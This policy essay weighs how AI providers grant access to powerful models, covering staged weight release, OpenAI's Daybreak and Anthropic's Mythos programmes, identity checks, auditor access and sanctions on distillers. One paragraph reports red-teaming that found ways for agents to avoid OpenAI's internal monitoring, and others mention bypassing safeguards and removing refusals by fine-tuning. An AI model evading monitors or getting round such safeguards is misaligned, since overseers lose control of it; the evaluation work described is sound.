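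Keeping the weights closed does not delay every attacker, though. Those who can get past a closed model's safeguards, or get the same help through harmless questions, can use its abilities from the first day. Others can't afford the hardware to run a very large open model, so even after release they are delayed until somebody hosts it cheaply or distils it into a smaller one.

#### What defenders can do with the time

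A six-month delay helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking skills, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote about similar skills in GLM-5.3. Six months may be long enough to repair a web browser, but a hospital can't replace all its scanners in that time.

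With capable open models in circulation, software makers have to deliver fixes almost as soon as they publish them, as well as find flaws early. The Firefox attacks worked because the fixes were public before users had received them, so the attacker could use each fix to locate the flaw. A longer lag between closed and open models would give software makers more time to change how they work, but they would still have to change.

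### Releasing in stages

A developer can give defenders some of this time by opening a model gradually. Thinking Machines suggests starting with API access for a limited group, then offering a monitored public service, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Meanwhile, selected defenders and researchers could get fine-tuning access or full access to the model's internals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

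Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, argues that such services already provide most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor customers and revoke their access. Hosted fine-tuning may be enough for a small company that wants a specialised model, but not for a hospital that can't let its records leave the building or for anyone who worries that the provider might withdraw the service.

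The most prominent recent example is GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, and contrasts the temporary hold with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their best hacking models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after publication.

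Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this as an example of staged release in practice. But two weeks is very short, adding about 7 per cent to a lag of six and a half months. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it is hard to believe that the maintainers of the affected software could fix them all in that time. The simple attacks that Fasano and colleagues tried in September also suggest that the extra work on safeguards achieved little.

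A stage is worth the delay only if its results could change what happens next. Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a month, and that there is a 4 per cent chance that it has an unknown ability that would do 1,000 units of harm. A month of testing that would discover this ability half the time prevents, on average,

1,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 20 units of harm

at a cost of 10, so the developer should do the testing. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2 per cent. A second month that would catch only a tenth of the remaining cases prevents about 2 units of harm and still costs 10. The calculation assumes that the developer would withhold a model that failed. If it would publish anyway, the tests prevent nothing, although defenders may still benefit from the delay.

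Thinking Machines concedes it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses defined "red lines", and would set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones because there are fewer ways to limit the damage after release.

### Monitoring instead of restricting

Governments face the same decision for a whole market. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advised the government to monitor open models for growing risks rather than restrict them. Open models were only slightly further behind closed models then than they are now. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out that year, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a model two months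 behind the best can do more now than it could in 2024.

No equally clear policy seems to have replaced the NTIA's advice. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and The Next Web reported the same month that a voluntary White House framework left them out. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. An American ban on publishing weights would not have changed the overall lag in December, because the best open model was Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one.

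In its full assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. It assessed GLM-5.3 in September, some weeks after the weights came out. Defenders can use such tests to learn what attackers can now do, but a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public. To prevent harm from a release, a government would therefore have to test the model before publication and decide in advance which results would justify asking the developer to wait.

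## Deciding who gets which kind of access

A provider has options between granting a form of access to everyone and refusing it to everyone. For each form, it can look for the control that addresses the threat while taking the least away from the people who need the access. The table lists a suggested control for each form.

| Access | Who needs it | Threat it opens | Least restrictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
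| Text | Almost everyone | Distillation; harmful tasks split into harmless questions | Monitoring of linked accounts, with caps on suspicious groups |
| Token probabilities | Developers who rank or check answers; safety testers | Recovery of the last layer; richer training data | A few top tokens only, and no logit bias |
| Reasoning traces | Customers investigating an agent's mistake; auditors | Better training data; leaked secrets | Individual traces on request, after a check for private or dangerous material |
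| Relaxed filters | Security teams, biologists, chemists | Direct help with an attack | Proof of identity and purpose, for one field at a time |
| Fine-tuning service | Companies that adapt a model to one job | Removal of refusals | Tests of the finished model before the customer can use it |
| Weights | Hospitals with confidential records; researchers who study a model's internals | Permanent loss of control | Release in stages; for researchers, supervised work on the provider's machines |

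In practice, most trusted access programmes offer relaxed filters. These are not on the ladder of access because they change what the model will do for a user without letting the user see more of the model.

### One researcher, three requests

Suppose a self-employed security researcher is checking a water company's control software, with the company's written permission. The researcher wants an OpenAI model to write working attacks on suspected flaws to prove that they are real, which requires relaxed cybersecurity filters. Log-probabilities would help the researcher sort thousands of warnings by confidence. The model's full reasoning would show why it dismissed a piece of code as safe.

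OpenAI relaxes its filters through Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's description at the end of November 2026, individuals could apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Those approved would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but GPT-6.2 Astra would keep its standard safeguards.

The freelance contract causes another difficulty. OpenAI lets Daybreak users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which the researcher has. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services", which fairly describes the researcher's work. The water company could apply instead, but the programme's terms cover only a customer's own personnel, so it would have to ask whether a contractor counts as personnel.

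The other two requests, for log-probabilities and raw reasoning, are harder to meet. GPT-6 Sol can apparently return log-probabilities only with its reasoning switched off, so the researcher couldn't get both for the same response. OpenAI doesn't give customers the full reasoning at all, and its usage policies forbid attempts to extract it. OpenAI's description of Daybreak doesn't mention either kind of access.

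OpenAI is right to be strictest about who gets relaxed filters, since a working attack on a water system is dangerous in the wrong hands. Its refusal to show these approved users the model's reasoning is harder to justify. If OpenAI released 200 checked traces a month to each of them, a distiller posing as a researcher would need more than 330 years to collect the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek trained its R1 students. Even a distiller with 50 approved front companies would need over six years. A trace might contain attack methods that the model left out of its answer, but OpenAI would already have approved the user to receive such methods.

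The researcher could also download GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards and gives access to log-probabilities and reasoning. The model is expensive to run and less capable than the best closed ones, but OpenAI would not see how the researcher used it. A provider that refuses honest specialists too often may push them towards models that nobody monitors.

### Who gets into Daybreak

OpenAI started the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By the end of November the tiers looked like this:

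| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, organisations, governments | Organisations only |
| Fewer refusals | No | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, some earlier models | Also GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models |
| Specialised hacking models | No | No | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

In an internal OpenAI evaluation, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Much of the gap between the tiers presumably comes from refusals, so it reflects differences in permission more than in skill.

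A company that applies must first pass a "Know Your Business" check by Persona, an identity verification firm. OpenAI then reviews whether the company is suitable, based on its intended use, the risks, and how much it could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Companies in the Red tier must require their staff to use single sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved IP addresses. After approval, the relaxed filters stay off until an administrator enables them.

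These checks establish who the customer is much better than what the customer is doing. A genuine security firm could still use the model against somebody else's network. OpenAI therefore also has GPT-6 Cyber check in more often when a user asks for something high-risk, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

The terms put most of the remaining risk on the customer. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer is responsible for all activity through its approved accounts and keys, and must cover third parties' claims that arise from any use in breach of the terms. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A large bank can absorb that risk, but a stolen key might bankrupt a two-person security firm.

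By September 2026, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. It gave priority to those with little money for security, such as water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software.

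Admitting more defenders also makes it more likely that one of them will leak access. If each organisation independently had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one loss would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for n organisations. That is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200 and 86 per cent with 2,000. The 0.1 per cent is invented, and water companies with few security staff may well be easier to rob than banks. But a provider can close a stolen account, so a programme of this size can tolerate some losses if it notices them quickly.

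Some users have complained about the terms of access. In the autumn, OpenAI told people who used Daybreak Blue on personal accounts that it would use their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share data. Many feared that OpenAI would train a model that would compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The worry is still understandable, because a security researcher's sessions may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

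### Anthropic's smaller circle

Anthropic has given far fewer organisations access to its Mythos models. About 50 had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on June 2, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. The first group consisted mainly of large technology, cloud, cybersecurity and financial firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The second group was broader, with power, healthcare and communications organisations among its members and 15 countries represented, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

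A week later, Anthropic released two models. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. Mythos 5, which had some of these safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic expected Fable's filters to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and said they would sometimes block harmless requests.

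The main argument for limiting access to a few users is that the models work quickly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An attacker with such a model could have an attack ready long before a system administrator who waits a day installs the fix.

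Organisations without access have had no clear way to get it. In June, Anthropic was working on a more standard access programme but gave no timeline. It also planned a programme for biologists. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

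Governments have also had to wait for access. Quartz (2026) noted in May that OpenAI had offered the European Union its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, while Anthropic had yet to offer comparable access. Anthropic also declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. There is a good reason for this, since thieves could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal, but withholding the names also stops outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose the organisations that most needed help. A provider could publish its criteria and the number of applicants and rejections in each sector and country without naming anyone.

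#### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, and separately postponed the pre-training of its next one from November to January. Existing models remain available during the postponement, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to other projects, including alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

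The pause on general release matters more for access. Customers keep the models they have, but for now any new model could reach only selected users. The longer the pause lasts, the more an organisation loses by not being selected, and the more it matters how Anthropic picks its partners.

Anthropic announced the pause as people in AI safety were growing more critical of the company, and its shares rose afterwards, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise suggests that investors expected the pause to cost little, though it doesn't show that Anthropic acted for appearances. Other companies' willingness to follow may therefore depend on whether their own investors would be as relaxed.

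### Checking identity

Providers increasingly ask API customers to prove who they are, even outside trusted access programmes. An identity check makes each fraudulent account more expensive, because an attacker needs a stolen or borrowed identity as well as an email address. The added cost matters less when each account can send many requests before the provider closes it.

If a convincing false identity cost $20, identities would have added about $5 to the cost of each request in the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI, which made about four requests per user. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign against Claude, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. Their identities would have cost $70,000, or about 2 cents per exchange, even if Anthropic had closed every account that night. Identity checks are therefore a much better defence against campaigns that send few requests from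 each account, which per-account limits fail to stop, than against campaigns that send many.

Identity checks don't stop someone from using a key stolen from a real customer, or a real customer from selling their conversations to a laboratory. They also exclude honest people who lack suitable documents or have good reason not to give their names, such as a journalist in a repressive country who wants help translating a leaked report. Excluding these people seems too harmful to justify identity checks for ordinary text access. A provider could let unverified customers use the model at a low volume and require identification only for heavy use or for the riskier forms of access.

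### Auditors and academics

An independent auditor usually needs more access than a customer, because the auditor wants to know what a model could do as well as what it normally does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for this. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor work with the model's weights and internal calculations, which allows stronger attacks, fine-tuning and closer study of how the model reaches its answers. The paper also argues that auditors should see supporting material, including training methods, data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

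A model may refuse every dangerous question in a black-box test because it lacks the knowledge to answer or because it has learned to refuse. An auditor with fine-tuning access can find out which by training the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. If the model has the knowledge, preventing misuse depends on the refusals holding, and the auditor should say so in the report.

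A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, the auditor could run tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The developer has to trust the auditor with some secrets, but it already trusts many of its employees with more.

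A provider may close the accounts of academics who investigate its model without an invitation, or sue them for breaking its rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to commit to two safe harbours for researchers who act in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. The legal one would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical one would protect them from losing their accounts.

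A distiller could claim to be a researcher, so someone has to verify who is applying for research access. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies could leave this verification to universities or trusted non-profits, which would also stop a company from excluding its critics. The check could be simple. A study of jailbreaks needs hundreds or thousands of requests, so a provider could cap a researcher's account well below the millions that a large distillation campaign sends.

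A safe harbour protects people when they use access they already have. It would not give an auditor the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, for instance, unless the company also made an exception to its ban on extracting that reasoning.

Some outside evaluators got much deeper access in 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one from the independent evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also discovered that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which they couldn't have learned by querying the public API.

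METR also reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In both cases the company decided whether to give the evaluators access. Amodei has proposed to change this. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, in his November essay, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". That would meet most of what Casper and colleagues asked for, provided the company could not choose its own evaluators or dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

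### What governments have done

The White House stated its position on distillation in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on April 23, 2026. The memorandum found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to CNAS, it committed the government to sharing information with American AI companies and previewed steps to hold the distillers accountable. It did not impose penalties itself, and most of those that CNAS recommends need a further order or a new law.

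Two bills would supply some of that law:

- **The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283)** would have the State Department assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of the companies behind them. It would authorise sanctions that freeze a company out of the American financial system. Officials would also have to decide formally whether to put each company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with controlled goods unless they get a licence.
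- **The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683)** would let the Commerce Department regulate the use of controlled technology from abroad, through cloud services and AI companies' APIs.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the first bill unanimously on April 22. In early June, CNAS was still urging Congress to enact both.

The second bill addresses a gap in the export rules. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department did not count a model's answers as controlled items, so an American company might still lawfully answer DeepSeek's requests even if the government put DeepSeek on the Entity List. CNAS suggests the president could close the gap sooner by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and forbidding Americans to serve named companies.

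The government soon acted on access more directly. About a week after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the government issued an export control directive to suspend access to both models, according to a notice beside Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*. The directive is hard to reconcile with the view that export rules don't cover APIs, unless officials relied on a different power or had changed their interpretation. By September, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to the public. The episode showed customers that a government can suspend access to a model even when the provider has promised it.

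China is also considering export controls but would set different limits. Its commerce ministry published a draft on October 16 that covers 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology that is already public through open releases or papers, so a foreign company that has downloaded Kimi K3 would be unaffected. Exporting the weights of a future Chinese model might require a licence, though the draft promises a simpler procedure for open-source exports.

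The American bill and the Chinese draft reflect different fears. American officials want power over the API because they worry that rivals will learn from a model's answers. China's draft leaves the API open, so Chinese companies can keep earning money abroad from models that stay on their own machines.

### How hard to press

CNAS wants the American government to use nearly all of these powers. It recommends sanctions first on the resellers that sell fraudulent access, then on Chinese developers if they don't stop. It argues that no single company can see enough to defeat the distillers alone. Some resellers already treat account closures as a routine expense, and one lists a "ban cost" in its accounts.

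CNAS also has milder proposals. American companies hesitate to exchange information about suspicious customers because they fear violating competition law or the Stored Communications Act, a privacy statute. Official guidance could clarify what they may share. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from prompts, so that two companies can tell when they have received the same prompt without showing it to each other. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word of the prompt changes, so the companies would need a hash that produces similar codes for similar prompts.

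These measures inconvenience honest customers relatively little, which is a good reason to try them first. Cloud companies may still find them awkward to adopt. Amazon, for instance, promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the developers of the models it hosts.

A Just Security article also favours sanctions but is more explicit about the risks. It proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then forbidding American cloud companies to supply them with computing power for training, and imposing full financial sanctions only if they carried on. The later steps would hurt businesses and governments that already use Chinese models. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process. To limit these risks, the article proposes that each penalty come with clear conditions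 for lifting it and a narrow exception for talks on AI safety.

The precedent the article cites gives some reason to doubt that the first step would achieve much. The Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. Nineteen months later the company released GLM-5.3, the open model whose hacking ability alarmed Anthropic. The listing may have slowed Z.ai, but it didn't stop it. Just Security notes that listed Chinese companies have sometimes set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks.

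Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, puts more weight on engineering. According to Semafor, he told reporters that it is reasonable for the public to care about distillation, but that when it comes to solving it, "ultimately, there is a technical question". OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to spot customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of training data.

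This disagreement is smaller than it looks, since OpenAI has also pressed the government to act. Engineering can make distillation more expensive, but Just Security objects that a laboratory that fails today loses nothing by trying again tomorrow. Sanctions would make getting caught more damaging. But they depend on correct attribution, and the errors in the agencies' September advisory suggest that the government's records aren't yet good enough to identify who is responsible. Penalties against resellers who demonstrably sell stolen access are easier to justify than penalties against a laboratory that may have bought it from them.

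### Security and self-interest

Critics can point out that nearly every measure discussed here also protects the leading companies from competition. CNAS observes that American developers' strategies depend on having better proprietary models than their rivals. Hidden reasoning makes it harder for any start-up, American or Chinese, to train a competing model. At the briefing where Brockman discussed distillation, he also argued that Chinese open models would not undercut OpenAI on price. Trusted access can also favour established companies. The first Mythos partners were mostly large firms, which repaired their products while their smaller competitors had to wait.

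Critics also accuse American laboratories of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American laboratories in American courts, and that the government's interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military doesn't depend on whether the companies have behaved well.

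The last part of the reply is the strongest, because a policy can serve a company's interests and still be right, but that doesn't justify every measure. Filters against hacking would make sense even for a company with no competitors, whereas a contract that forbids an American university from training a harmless small model on a chatbot's answers would not, and the military argument doesn't justify it either.

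Sanctions on Chinese developers fall between these cases. If full sanctions made it legally risky to use Moonshot's later models, OpenAI and Anthropic would have one less competitor, but Thinking Machines, one of the few American companies that publish strong open models, would lose a source of teacher models. The government could reduce this side effect by explicitly allowing Americans to keep using published weights.
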